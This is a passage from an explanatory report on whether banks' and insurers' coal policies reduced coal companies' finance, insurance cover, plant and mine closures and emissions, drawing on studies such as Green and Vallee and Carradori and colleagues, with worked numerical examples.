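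Adding region and the environmental rating to the analysis raised the share it explained to about half. European banks had the strictest policies, which may reflect government policy, although they also faced some of the most active campaign groups. Public lenders followed their governments directly, as the World Bank did in 2013. For commercial banks, the evidence for a link with government policy is mainly timing. France's export credit agency stopped supporting nearly all coal plants in September 2015, shortly before Paris hosted the climate conference, and Natixis announced its policy a month later. When Crédit Agricole stopped financing new coal plants in 2016, it cited that year's UN climate conference. The state-controlled Bank of China published its first coal policy in September 2021, the same month Xi made his promise at the United Nations.

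## Whether coal companies lost bank finance

A bank that refuses to finance a coal company changes the company's plans only if other lenders do not replace the money. Green and Vallee found that coal companies with close ties to banks with strict coal policies borrowed less and closed more power plants. Economists who studied other campaigns and pledges found much weaker effects, or none. Green and Vallee's result is probably right for the companies it describes, but at least half of the companies in their sample had no earlier ties to a bank with a coal policy, and the world kept building coal plants.

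### What theory predicts

When some investors refuse to hold shares in polluting companies, the rest have to bear more of those companies' risk. They accept this only at a lower share price, which raises the companies' cost of capital. In *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) built a model in which a polluter cleans up once this extra cost exceeds the cost of cleaning up. With realistic numbers, no polluter cleaned up until green investors controlled more than 20% of all funds, and at the time they controlled at most 10%.

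Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. In their formula, the rise in the cost of capital depends on the share of wealth that socially conscious investors control, the share of companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. In the United States these investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The two groups of shares move closely together, so other investors can swap one for the other at little extra risk and need little extra return to do so. The resulting rise is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company that raised $1 billion would have to earn its investors another $44,000 a year.

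Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that the investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to make a significant difference. They also looked at companies that joined or left the index tracked by the largest social index fund, and found little effect on share prices.

The argument works well for shares, which anyone can buy. Berk and van Binsbergen extend it to new funding, because they expect other investors to fund any profitable project. A bank loan to a mid-sized coal company is harder to replace, because a new bank knows less about the company and may suspect that the old one left for a good reason. Many banks also lend only in some regions or to some kinds of borrower. Green and Vallee argue that obstacles like these allow a refusal to hurt a company even when a fairly small share of lenders takes part. A refusal can only hurt companies that need outside money, as coal companies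 often do.

Expensive capital may also make a polluter worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, estimated that when capital cost more, companies with high emissions became dirtier, while those with low emissions hardly responded. A rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital went with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales, according to The Evidence-Based Investor, or four to five tonnes on other measures of that cost. A company short of money might, for example, put off replacing old equipment.

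Hartzmark and Shue measure emissions per dollar of sales, but the campaigners want companies to burn less coal in total. A utility that sells $1 billion of power a year and emits 5,000 tonnes per million dollars of sales emits 5 million tonnes a year. If expensive capital raises that rate by 6.2 tonnes but also makes the utility close a plant that brought in 5% of its sales, its total emissions fall to about 4.76 million tonnes. If it closes nothing, they rise slightly. The effect of a bank's refusal on total emissions therefore depends on whether the company shrinks.

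### How Green and Vallee measured exposure

The coal industry was declining in several countries when banks adopted their policies, so a fall in coal lending is, by itself, weak evidence that the policies worked. Green and Vallee looked for coal companies that differed mainly in which banks they used. They started with the 935 companies on the Global Coal Exit List and found loans or bonds for 486 of them. These companies produce about 75% of the world's coal and own 76% of its coal power capacity.

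The study then gave each bank a strength score for every year, equal to the share of the 14 hypothetical deals it would refuse. A bank without a policy scored zero. Banks appear to have kept to their policies. In the September 2024 version of the study, a bank with a policy in force supplied about 26% less coal debt than expected from its own past and the general trend.

To measure a company's exposure, Green and Vallee multiplied each bank's past share of the company's borrowing by that bank's strength score and added up the results. They used shares from 2009 to 2013, before most of the policies existed, so a company's shares would stay the same even if it later switched banks to escape a policy.

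Here is the calculation for two invented miners in the same country, Northern Coal and Southern Coal. Each borrowed $1 billion from the same three banks between 2009 and 2013, but in different proportions:

| | Strength score in 2020 | Northern's borrowing | Southern's borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 0.50 | $500 million | $100 million |
| Bank B | 0.14 | $300 million | $100 million |
| Bank C | 0 | $200 million | $800 million |
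| Exposure in 2020 | | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Northern's exposure is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.29. Both companies had an exposure of zero in 2013, when none of the banks had a policy. If Northern's borrowing fell relative to Southern's as the policies tightened, the policies are a likely cause. Green and Vallee compared companies of similar size in the same country and year, so a national carbon tax or a fall in local electricity demand that affected both miners would not distort the result.

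Green and Vallee also compared different banks' lending to the same company in the same year. If Northern wanted less money because coal prices had fallen, it would probably borrow less from all three banks. If it borrowed less mainly from Bank A, Bank A probably refused. They found that companies did borrow less from the banks with stricter policies. The difference was more than twice as large for companies that depended heavily on coal as for those that did not.

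### Whether the companies found other lenders

Companies whose exposure to banks' coal policies was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between a typical company and the average, issued about 15% less debt a year, according to the September 2024 version of Green and Vallee. In January 2024 they estimated 20%, and a blog post about their work for ECGI, a network of researchers on corporate governance, reported 25% for companies under strict policies compared with their peers. All three estimates show a reduction, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

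Most of the fall in borrowing came from companies that issued no debt in a given year. Higher exposure lowered the chance of issuing any debt by about three percentage points. Companies that did borrow did not clearly borrow less. This pattern is consistent with banks refusing to lend to some coal companies at all.

Small companies and companies that do little besides coal lost the most bank finance. Miners also appear to have lost more than power companies, even though banks' policies are stricter on power plants than on mines. Green and Vallee's explanation is that utilities can raise money for wind or gas, which coal policies usually allow. In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, said its banking relationships were strong, but by 2023 he found it "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding".

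Green and Vallee also traced what happened when the American miner CONSOL Energy renewed a $400 million credit line:

| Banks | Commitment before | Commitment after |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that left | $281.6 million | $0 |
| Five that stayed | $118.4 million | $157.0 million |
| Five that joined | $0 | $103.0 million |
| Total | $400.0 million | $260.0 million |

Citibank, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse were among the lenders that left CONSOL, and smaller ones such as Summit Community Bank and Dollar Bank joined. CONSOL replaced about half of the credit it lost, whereas Berk and van Binsbergen would expect it to replace all of it and campaigners want it to replace none. These figures are borrowing limits, and CONSOL may not have needed the $140 million it did not replace.

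Across the whole sample, Green and Vallee found no sign that banks without coal policies lent more to the exposed companies. They estimate that this lending fell by about 5%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 18% to a rise of 9%, so some banks could have stepped in undetected. Lending by non-banks rose slightly, and the companies did not clearly issue more shares.

The databases could also miss loans from private funds. To check, Green and Vallee read the debt agreements that 38 listed American coal companies had disclosed between 2015 and 2021. They found 41 deals missing from their data, worth $11.9 billion, compared with $836 billion of recorded deals. None came solely from non-bank lenders. The check is convincing for listed American companies, but loans to a Chinese utility that borrows from a single state-owned bank may not appear in these databases, and 54% of the companies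 in the sample are Asian.

Company accounts offer another test because they include debts that the databases miss. In the January 2024 version, higher exposure was associated with a fall of about 28% in long-term debt. Accounts were available for fewer companies, but the result makes it unlikely that borrowing missing from the databases fully replaced the lost finance.

### Plant closures and emissions

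Green and Vallee then followed individual power plants. Before 2015, an owner's exposure did not predict which plants would close. After 2015, one standard deviation more exposure made a plant about 41% more likely to close in any given year. They measured exposure here as each owner's highest level over time, and one standard deviation was about 0.24, close to the gap between Northern and Southern. With that much more exposure, a plant with a 2% chance of closing each year would have a 2.8% chance instead, and its chance of closing within ten years would rise from 18% to 25%.

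Green and Vallee obtained emissions data for 396 power stations in the United States, the European Union and Australia. With one standard deviation more exposure, annual emissions were lower by nearly 9% of their 2014 level. Closures explain part of this fall, but stations that stayed open also emitted almost 6% less, and Green and Vallee think it likely that they ran less. In the September 2024 version of the paper, they also test carbon intensity and find no detectable change. At these stations, there was therefore no sign of the dirtier operation that Hartzmark and Shue would lead one to fear when owners lose bank credit. The test covers only richer countries, where regulators also limit how dirty a plant can be.

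To estimate how much the bank policies cut emissions worldwide, Green and Vallee first estimated how likely a coal plant is to close at each age. They calculated that the policies made the average plant, weighted by capacity, about 20% more likely to close each year. They then removed that increase, so a plant with a 2.4% chance of closing would have had a 2.0% chance without the policies. The avoided emissions are what the plants that closed because of the policies would have emitted.

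In the January 2024 version, this came to about one gigatonne (a billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2022. In the version that Green and Vallee published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2025, it came to 0.62 gigatonnes. The earlier figure left out emissions from the power that replaced the closed plants, and Green and Vallee noted then that including them would roughly halve the figure. The published figure is for emissions "from energy production", so it probably makes some allowance for them.

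The saving of 0.62 gigatonnes is about what 12.5 million petrol cars emit over their lifetimes, using Green and Vallee's figure per car. It is small compared with the cuts that climate targets require. In January 2024, Green and Vallee projected that existing policies would save 15 gigatonnes by 2050, while keeping warming below 2°C requires cutting 126 gigatonnes from coal power.

The calculation also assumes that companies will build the plants they have announced and no others. If one company closes a plant because its bank left, and another builds a new coal plant to supply the same customers, the estimate still counts the closure as a saving.

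### Other explanations for the result

Green and Vallee's comparison works only if nothing besides bank policy made Northern borrow less than Southern. Bank A might, for example, have noticed that its coal clients were failing and adopted a strict policy because it had little business left to lose. Northern's borrowing would then have fallen even without the policy.

The evidence is mostly against this explanation. Neither a bank's past growth in coal lending nor its coal clients' past borrowing predicted how strict its policy would be. Between 2009 and 2013, the exposed companies' borrowing grew, if anything, slightly faster than that of the others. A general decline among companies like Northern would also not explain why their borrowing fell most from their strictest banks.

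The borrowing of exposed companies may have started to fall in 2014, before the first large commercial banks announced restrictions, which makes the fall harder to attribute to the policies. Green and Vallee suggest that banks changed their lending somewhat before they published their policies, which is plausible. But a fall in coal prices could also have reduced borrowing in this way, if it hurt some miners more than others of the same size in the same country and the harder-hit miners happened to use the banks that later became strict.

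The result also depends heavily on a few banks. Ten banks account for about 88% of the weight in the estimate, according to a breakdown in the January 2024 version of Green and Vallee. ING alone accounts for 37%, although it had supplied less than 1% of coal companies' debt. The estimate from ING's clients alone is roughly half the overall effect. JPMorgan Chase's clients show almost no effect, and Westpac's show a rise in borrowing. Citi's and Standard Chartered's clients show such large falls that, after weighting, these two banks contribute about 70% of the ten banks' combined effect with only a tenth of the total weight.

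Estimates for single banks are noisy, so this does not overturn the finding, but something specific to the clients of Citi and Standard Chartered could explain much of it. The comparisons between companies and between lenders to one company agree with the data on closures, so a real effect is the most likely explanation, though its size is much less certain.

### Why other studies found little

Banks adopted policies to restrict loans for mountaintop removal coal mining before they adopted broader coal policies. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) studied loans from the 80 largest coal lenders between 2000 and 2020. On average, the mountaintop removal policies did not reduce the number or size of loans to companies that used the method, or make the terms worse, and those companies did not mine less coal with it. Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks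 in the affected states did cut such loans. The paper concludes that banks probably announced the policies because of pressure and to improve their green credentials.

Output from mines with mountaintop removal permits fell by more than 70% between 2008 and 2016, almost twice the fall in American coal output as a whole, according to Wells Fargo's coal policy. Haushalter and colleagues' results suggest that bank policies had little to do with the decline, so it is weak evidence that the campaign succeeded.

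Mountaintop removal supplied only about 7% of American coal in 2010. That year, Kroll (2010) wrote in Mother Jones that Wall Street's retreat "could seriously wound the industry". Many companies that used the method had other mines to borrow against, and a bank that refused only companies "engaged primarily" in mountaintop removal could keep lending to the rest. A broad coal policy is harder to avoid, at least for a company that sells nothing but coal.

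Operation Choke Point pressed only a few banks, so the payday lenders in Sachdeva and colleagues' study could replace the credit they lost. Green and Vallee estimate that the banks that have adopted coal policies previously supplied about 60% of the coal industry's debt, so a coal company that loses its bank may find that the next one has a policy too. If they are right, limiting a coal company's loans takes a smaller share of the market than the 80% that Berk and van Binsbergen think is needed to move share prices.

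Green and Vallee also cite two studies of broader climate pledges. Sastry and colleagues found that banks with such pledges did not cut their lending more than other banks. This is not surprising, because a pledge to reach net zero by 2050, unlike a good coal policy, does not specify which clients to refuse this year.

Kacperczyk and Peydró studied banks that had joined the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets. These banks shifted credit away from polluting companies, partly by lending more to cleaner ones, but the polluters' emissions did not fall. Many large polluters can fund their plants from profits or borrow elsewhere when a few banks lend less. Green and Vallee tested whether banks in the initiative could explain the effect they had found from banks' coal policies. Ties to those banks made no clear difference to a coal company's borrowing, and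 accounting for them hardly changed the estimated effect of the coal policies.

These studies suggest that refusing to lend works when most of a company's likely lenders do it, when they refuse the company as a whole, and when the company cannot grow without loans. A small coal miner in a country whose banks have strict policies meets all three conditions. An oil company with large profits does not, and neither does a coal company in a country where the government owns the banks.

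### Why the world kept building coal plants

Coal still supplied more than a third of the world's electricity in 2023, and most of the plants are in China, India and Southeast Asia, according to *Financing Coal Phase-out*, a paper from the French climate finance institute I4CE. The strictest bank policies are in Europe. Nine of the ten banks that matter most in Green and Vallee's estimate are Western, and the other is Singapore's DBS. Hardly any Chinese banks had a coal policy by 2023, and President Xi's 2021 promise covered only plants abroad. Chinese power companies can therefore still borrow at home for new plants. Indian utilities can also borrow from state-owned lenders.

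The 20% rise in the chance of closure that Green and Vallee estimated is an average over all the world's plants, most of which they treated as unexposed to the policies. If every owner were as exposed as the average company with ties to a strict bank, the rise would be 88%. So the existing policies have less than a quarter of the effect they could have if they were equally strict but covered every owner.

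Bank policies can make exposed companies close more coal plants even while the world's coal capacity grows. Suppose the world has 1,000 gigawatts of coal plants, exposed companies own a quarter of them, and every company would close 2% of its capacity each year without the policies. If the policies raise that rate to 2.8% among exposed companies, those companies close 7 gigawatts a year instead of 5, while the others still close 15. If companies also open 40 gigawatts of new plants a year, world capacity grows by 18 gigawatts instead of 20, even though closures at exposed companies have risen by 40%.

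The true saving could be smaller still. I4CE's *Response to GFANZ APAC on financing the early retirement of coal-fired power* warns that the other companies might build more because the exposed ones have closed plants, and that the risk of replacement is high where the government has not committed to stop building coal plants. If so, bank policies are most useful in countries whose governments already want to leave coal, but coal would have declined soonest in those countries anyway.

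Banks can also move their lending abroad. *Green Transparency Policy Gaps and Hidden Regulatory Arbitrage in Global Banking* (Chen, Lepetit and colleagues, 2026) followed 693 banks in 118 countries from 2010 to 2023. When a bank's home country tightened its climate disclosure rules, the bank lent more to polluting industries in countries with weaker rules. The study examined disclosure laws rather than coal policies, and a coal policy that covers the whole bank should prevent this shift. But several banks' coal policies had exceptions for poorer countries, where companies were planning most of the new plants.

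According to Moore's figures for the first half of 2026, owners have also put more of their own money into coal. Green and Vallee found no clear rise in share issues among exposed companies, but share issues would not capture a state-owned utility paying for a plant from its profits. The shift could mean that bank loans have become scarce, or that coal plants now belong mostly to companies that never needed loans. In either case, many owners can build coal plants without borrowing from banks.

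Closing plants that already run is harder than stopping new ones, because an operating plant earns money and needs its lenders only when it refinances. Around 20% of major banks have set deadlines for ending their coal business, and few finance the early closure of plants, according to *Unloading Coal Exposure*, from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group. Indonesia was meant to be a model for closing plants early. In 2022 the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Union and others offered it a deal, now worth $21.4 billion, to move away from coal. The centrepiece was the early closure of the first Cirebon plant, which Indonesia abandoned in December 2025, according to *Why the World's Most Ambitious Coal Phase‑Out Deal Has Failed* (Daley and Lawrie, 2026).

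## The Insure Our Future campaign and the withdrawal of insurers from coal

A coal company that loses its bank can sometimes pay for a mine from its own profits, but American law does not let it run the mine without insurance. Climate groups have graded insurers on their coal policies since 2017, and by 2024, 25 of the 30 large insurers on their list had restricted cover for coal. *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, July 2026 version), a study of American mines, found that insurers with coal policies dropped mines and that other insurers replaced only about two-thirds of the lost relationships. More of the affected mines then closed. There is much less evidence from other countries.

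### Why campaigners chose insurers

The campaign started as Unfriend Coal and published its first scorecard of insurers in 2017. It later became Insure Our Future and extended its demands to oil and gas. Peter Bosshard, who wrote the 2022 scorecard, called insurance "the Achilles heel of the fossil fuel industry" (Fortune, 2022), because investors are unlikely to pay for a large project that cannot get cover. Insurers can also withdraw sooner than banks, because most policies last only a year.

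Leaving coal also costs an insurer little. Khan (2024) estimates in *Within Our Power*, the campaign's eighth scorecard, that coal, oil and gas clients supply less than 2% of the premiums of 28 large insurers. Carradori and colleagues found no change in insurers' total premiums after they adopted policies restricting coal. Share prices fell by about half a percentage point relative to the market when 19 insurers announced their policies, but a fall that small could be chance.

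Khan also argues that insuring fossil fuels is bad business, because the 28 insurers earned $11.3 billion in premiums from it in 2023 and bore an estimated $10.6 billion of losses from climate change. This argument is weaker. An insurer that drops its fossil fuel clients loses their premiums but still pays nearly all of its climate-related claims, because one insurer's departure hardly changes the weather. Insurers as a group might gain if they all left and emissions fell, but each would do better if only the others left. They can also pass higher losses on to customers, as Khan acknowledges.

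Much of the campaign has been public. In October 2021, activists dressed as the chief executives of Swiss Re, Munich Re and Lloyd's of London protested outside a reinsurance conference in Baden-Baden (photograph in Common Dreams, *Climate Scorecard Shows Insurance Industry 'Pouring Gasoline on the Fire'*, 2021). Lloyd's is a marketplace in which many insurers share risks. In 2024, Zurich stopped insuring new metallurgical coal projects and new oil and gas extraction after weeks of protests.

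### How the campaign scores insurers

Each year the campaign sends a questionnaire to about 30 large insurers and reinsurers and uses published policies for those that do not reply. Seventeen replied in 2024. It then scores their policies on coal and on oil and gas from 0 to 10, and their investments separately. Carradori and colleagues list five criteria for the insurance scores:

- which new projects the policy rules out
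- which types of cover it applies to
- how it defines a fossil fuel company, and whether the definition tightens over time
- whether the insurer has targets for cutting its clients' emissions
- whether it checks clients' human rights records, including the consent of indigenous peoples

The type of cover matters most for reinsurers. In facultative reinsurance, the reinsurer decides whether to take a share of a single risk, such as a coal plant. In treaty reinsurance, it takes a share of everything in a local insurer's portfolio. A reinsurer that refuses facultative cover for a coal plant may therefore still pay part of the bill through a treaty if the plant burns down. In 2024 only four reinsurers (Hannover Re, Munich Re, SCOR and Swiss Re) planned to remove coal from their treaties, and Khan calls their policies vague.

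These are some of the 2024 scores:

| Insurer | Home country | Coal | Oil and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz | Germany | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Zurich | Switzerland | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Generali | Italy | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Swiss Re | Switzerland | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Munich Re | Germany | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| AIG | United States | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Chubb | United States | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Lloyd's | Britain | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | United States | 0.0 | 0.0 |

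Lloyd's is one of the 25 insurers counted as having coal restrictions, which shows how little that count can mean. Of the 30 insurers, 18 refused to cover new coal mines and plants, eight had set dates for leaving coal, and only six refused companies that were developing new coal projects. As with the banks, more insurers would refuse a project than a client. The campaign also changes its criteria, so an insurer's score can change even if its policy doesn't. In 2024 the campaign added metallurgical coal and gave more weight to new oil, gas and export terminals.

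### Early movers and holdouts

European insurers moved first. Carradori and colleagues searched insurers' websites and news reports for the date of each first coal policy. The table combines their dates with Khan's figures for the market share of all insurers that had restricted coal:

| Year | Scored insurers announcing a first coal policy | Running total | Share of direct insurance | Share of reinsurance |
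|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | SCOR, Zurich, AXA | 3 | about 6% | about 6% |
| 2018 | Generali, Allianz, Swiss Re, Munich Re | 7 | 12.9% | 25.3% |
| 2019 | Mapfre, QBE, HDI, Hannover Re, Chubb, Axis Capital, Liberty Mutual, The Hartford | 15 | 23.2% | 40.0% |
| 2020 | Sompo, Tokio Marine, MS&AD, Samsung Fire & Marine, Lloyd's | 20 | 26.5% | 51.1% |
| 2021 | None | 20 | 32.5% | 54.2% |
| 2022 | Convex, Travelers, AIG | 23 | 40.4% | 56.2% |

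Aviva and Ping An also have policies, but their dates are unknown. The campaign's own count, which includes insurers it does not score, rose from 35 in 2021 to 41 in 2022, according to Coal Action Network's *How global insurers compare on fossil fuels in 2022*. That report put their market share at 62% of reinsurance and 39% of primary insurance (cover sold directly to the client). Khan's later chart shows 56% and 40% for the same year, so the 62% may not be exact. Progress then slowed, with the number of scored insurers with coal restrictions rising only from 24 in 2023 to 25 in 2024. Berkshire Hathaway, Starr, W.R. Berkley, Everest and the Chinese insurer PICC still had none in 2024.

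Carradori and colleagues also found that insurers were more likely to adopt policies if they were based in countries with stronger climate policies. Specialty insurers, which serve businesses and have no household customers to offend, were 31 percentage points less likely to do so, and companies without listed shares were 42 points less likely. These findings fit the campaigners' belief that public pressure works, although governments may explain part of the difference between countries. Insurers that earned an above-median share of their premiums from fossil fuels were 22 points less likely to adopt a policy, so the campaign had less success with the insurers that coal companies relied on most. Members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which has since broken up, had stricter coal policies than other insurers.

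### Oil and gas policies

Insurers restricted oil and gas later and less strictly than coal. Five large insurers adopted oil and gas restrictions in 2021, seven in 2022 and four in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2024). By the end of 2024, 23 of the 30 scored insurers had some restriction, and 11 European ones refused to cover new oil and gas extraction. Generali was the first to extend its rules to gas terminals and gas-fired plants, but the extension applies only to companies it considers slow to cut emissions.

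Japanese insurers have taken a different approach. Tokio Marine requires clients with high emissions to have a plan for cutting them by 2030. Sompo has announced a similar rule with a deadline of 2035, according to Insure Our Future's *Our best insurance is to keep fossil fuels in the ground*. Until those deadlines, either insurer can cover a new gas field.

At least one gas project has already replaced an insurer that withdrew. Chubb dropped the Rio Grande export terminal in Texas after protests by the Carrizo/Comecrudo Tribe, and AIG took over the cover.

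### American mines with European insurers

In 2023 the campaign checked insurers' promises by requesting the insurance certificates that American mines file with regulators. It found that large European insurers covered mines producing 30% of the country's coal in 2022. Lloyd's covered ten mines with 22.8% of national output, Zurich two mines with 4.9%, and Swiss Re one mine with 3%, according to Insurance Journal. Only AIG covered more coal than Lloyd's.

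Swiss Re replied that it "fully adheres to its thermal coal policy", which ends cover for thermal coal by 2030 in rich countries and by 2040 elsewhere. Zurich said it was committed to net zero by 2050 and was helping its customers to change. Lloyd's declined to comment. Swiss Re's reply is consistent with the campaign's finding, since a policy with a 2030 deadline allows an insurer to cover a mine in 2022.

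The 30% is the share of American coal that came from mines with at least one of these European insurers. A mine may have several insurers, each taking a different part of the risk, so these mines would not necessarily have lost all their cover if the European insurers had left.

### Certificates from 698 mines

Carradori and colleagues used the same kind of record on a much larger scale. They asked regulators in 25 states for every certificate since 2014 and received comparable data from nine. The 698 mines in the July 2026 version, up from 456 in an earlier one, produced 79% of American coal between 2014 and mid-2024. Three-quarters of the mines are in West Virginia and Pennsylvania. Kentucky, Ohio and Texas are missing because their regulators do not use the standard form.

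Each certificate names the mine's insurers and the dates and types of cover. The study found 56 insurance groups, of which 12 adopted a coal policy during the period. After adopting one, an insurer covered about 16% fewer mines than would otherwise be expected, or 3.7 fewer for the average insurer. The coal output of the mines it covered fell by 66%.

The 66% figure depends on which mines are counted. If the comparison includes only mines that stayed open throughout, the drop is 35% by number of mines and 53% by output. The withdrawal is substantial in both samples.

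These totals also don't show whether an insurer left a mine because of a coal policy or because the mine was dangerous or nearly bankrupt. Carradori and colleagues therefore compared insurers of the same mine in the same quarter, as Green and Vallee compared banks lending to the same company. If only the insurer with a new coal policy leaves, the policy is the more likely cause.

In an average quarter, 41% of the mine-insurer pairs in the data were active. Adopting a coal policy made an insurer's relationship with a mine 12.7 percentage points less likely to be active. There was no clear difference before adoption. The gap was 8.2 points in the second quarter after adoption and 17.3 points two quarters later, as one would expect if insurers let one-year insurance policies lapse.

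Insurers with stricter policies left coal more often, so the campaign's scores seem to reflect real differences in behavior. Insurers were much less likely to drop workers' compensation, which pays injured miners, than general liability, which pays for injuries and damage to outsiders. SCOR and Zurich explicitly exempt cover that protects workers. Zurich even became one of the main insurers of American mines in later years despite its high score, while Berkshire Hathaway, with no coal policy, reduced its coal business considerably.

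### Whether other insurers stepped in

Comparing insurers of the same mine can exaggerate how much insurance the mine loses. Suppose insurer A covers 100 mines and drops 13 of them, while insurer B goes from covering 50 of those mines to 58. The difference between the two insurers' changes is 21 mines, but the mines have lost only five insurance relationships overall.

Carradori and colleagues therefore also counted all the insurers of each mine. A mine dealt with about four insurers over the ten years, but only 1.8 on average covered it at any one time. They called a mine exposed if, between 2014 and 2016, it had at least one insurer that later adopted a coal policy. After the first such policy, the average number of insurers changed as follows:

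| Insurers per exposed mine | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| With a coal policy | 0.90 | −0.35 |
| Without a coal policy | 0.90 | +0.22 |
| All | 1.80 | −0.13 |

The insurers without coal policies replaced 0.22 of the 0.35 relationships lost, or 64%, and sold the mines more types of cover. The unreplaced 36% is uncertain because the overall fall of 0.13 is statistically significant only at the weakest conventional level. The true share could be much larger, or close to zero.

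A mine with fewer insurers may still have enough cover, because one insurer can provide everything the law requires. The certificates also contain little information about price. A mine might, for example, have replaced its lost cover in full but paid twice as much for it.

### Mine closures after insurers left

About a year after the first of its insurers adopted a coal policy, an exposed mine was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be abandoned than an unexposed one. In a typical quarter, 11% of the mines in the sample stood abandoned. Owners rarely reopen abandoned mines.

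Other methods gave mostly similar but less certain results. Over the whole period, exposure raised the abandonment rate by 4.2 points. The average rise over the 18 months after adoption was 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. Giving more weight to mines with several departing insurers also produced a rise that could be due to chance.

The comparison group is a bigger concern. Exposed mines make up 89% of the observations, so the main comparison relies on perhaps 35 unexposed mines out of 317. If those 35 happened to have better coal or steadier customers, they would have survived longer anyway. Carradori and colleagues found that the effect was not concentrated in small, unproductive or accident-prone mines. It was stronger in states with higher coal prices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that insurers left because the mines were failing.

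They also tried to estimate the effect on mines that lost an insurer. Losing an insurer because of its coal policy raised a mine's chance of being abandoned by about 6 percentage points, and losing one without finding a replacement raised it by about 12. They treat both figures as indicative, because policy adoption predicts the loss of insurers only moderately well. The difference makes sense, since a mine that finds another insurer has little reason to close.

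The effect on output at mines that stayed open is unclear. One method gave an estimated fall of about 24%, but it used only 67 mines. The study does not measure whether other mines replaced the closed mines' output, so it does not show how much less coal Americans burned. It has no data on insurance for oil and gas projects or mines abroad.

### Why losing cover can close a mine

Mines must have insurance to operate legally, so losing one of several insurers can stop a mine. Suppose a mine has one insurer for general liability and another for workers' compensation. If the liability insurer leaves, the mine may still have plenty of money, but it cannot legally operate until it finds a new liability policy or, where the state allows it, insures itself.

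A mine that loses its insurer may not have long to find another. A new insurer must usually hold a licence in the mine's state, which requires capital and a regulator's approval. It also knows less about the mine than the old insurer did. In 2014 only 32 insurance groups covered coal mines in the sample, and six that later adopted restrictions on coal covered half of the mines. The mines most at risk were therefore those whose remaining insurers would not take on more coal.

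The mining companies CONSOL Energy, Arch Resources and Alliance Resource Partners have warned in regulatory filings that they might lose cover because of insurers' climate policies. Companies list many unlikely risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weaker evidence than the closures.

### What mines did instead

Most mines that lost an insurer found another that had no coal policy. Insurers that never adopted a coal policy covered about 200 mines in 2014 and about 600 in 2024, counting a mine once for each of its insurers. The leading ones were Houston, BrickStreet and Argonaut, which are far less well known than Allianz or AXA.

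Self-insurance was rare among these mines. A company can set up its own insurer, called a captive, to cover only its own risks, but it then bears the losses itself. Captives are more common in the fossil fuel industry as a whole. Khan estimates that they took in $10 billion of premiums in 2023, compared with $22 billion for commercial insurers.

Some coal companies looked to the state for insurance. After insurers refused to renew cover for several members of North Dakota's Lignite Energy Council, a coal trade association, the consultancy Guidehouse produced a study of insurance for the state's Insurance Reserve Fund in 2022. A state insurance scheme would badly weaken the campaign, because a government that wants to keep its mines open has little reason to care about the campaign's scorecard.

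### Whether new coal plants became uninsurable

In 2022 the campaign claimed that new coal plants outside China were becoming uninsurable, and in 2024 Khan repeated the claim for both plants and mines. The campaign says on its website that, "except for a few laggards", most insurers have stopped covering new coal projects. But on its own scorecard, 12 of 30 large insurers did not exclude new coal mines and plants in 2024.

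The large market shares in the 2022 scorecard appear to be shares of all property and casualty insurance, not of coal insurance. The biggest insurer of fossil fuels by premiums, AEGIS of Bermuda, is not on the scorecard. Four of the five largest coal insurers are Chinese or Japanese. PICC has no coal restrictions, and Tokio Marine and Sompo have weak ones.

Even if every insurer with a policy against coal refused to cover a new coal plant, the plant could still find cover if enough others were willing. Suppose it needs $2 billion of reinsurance, and reinsurers would together take $5 billion of the risk if none objected. If reinsurers with 56% of that capacity refuse, the remaining $2.2 billion is enough, but if 62% refuse, the remaining $1.9 billion is not. In practice, many insurers with such policies would not refuse, and some would still cover part of the risk through reinsurance treaties.

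A coal project can be difficult to insure and still open. The campaign's *Insuring Our Future* (2021) devoted a chapter to "worsening insurance problems" at Adani's Carmichael coal mine in Australia, but the mine exported its first coal at the end of that year. The evidence supports the narrower claim that developers outside China have fewer insurers to choose from and probably pay more for cover. That could stop a project that has thin profits or a lender that insists on a well-known insurer, but it is less likely to stop one backed by a determined government.

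## Sales of coal, oil and gas assets to private owners

A company under pressure from its banks, insurers or shareholders can sell a coal mine instead of closing it. The buyer is often a private company, which publishes less information and has no public shareholders who could vote on a climate resolution. Some buyers are private equity funds, which buy companies or plants with money from pension funds and other large investors, usually along with borrowed money. In the United States, factories released about as much toxic pollution after such sales as before them. Studies disagree about whether new owners keep plants open longer, but the best evidence on power stations suggests that foreign companies do and private equity funds do not.

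### One plant in the accounts of its owner and its bank

Suppose a listed utility emits 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 5 million of them from one coal plant. The utility's shares and debt are worth $10 billion in total, and a bank has lent it $500 million. Banks commonly calculate their financed emissions, the emissions they attribute to their lending, from the share of each client's value that they have lent. This bank has lent 5% of the utility's value, so it counts 5% of the utility's emissions, or 1 million tonnes.

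The utility then sells the plant for $400 million to a private equity fund, which puts in $160 million and borrows the rest from a private credit fund. The utility has swapped a plant for cash, so its total value stays at $10 billion. The yearly figures change as follows:

| Million tonnes a year | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's reported emissions | 20 | 15 |
| Bank's financed emissions from the utility | 1 | 0.75 |
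| New owner's emissions, which it may not publish | 0 | 5 |
| What reaches the atmosphere | 20 | 20 |

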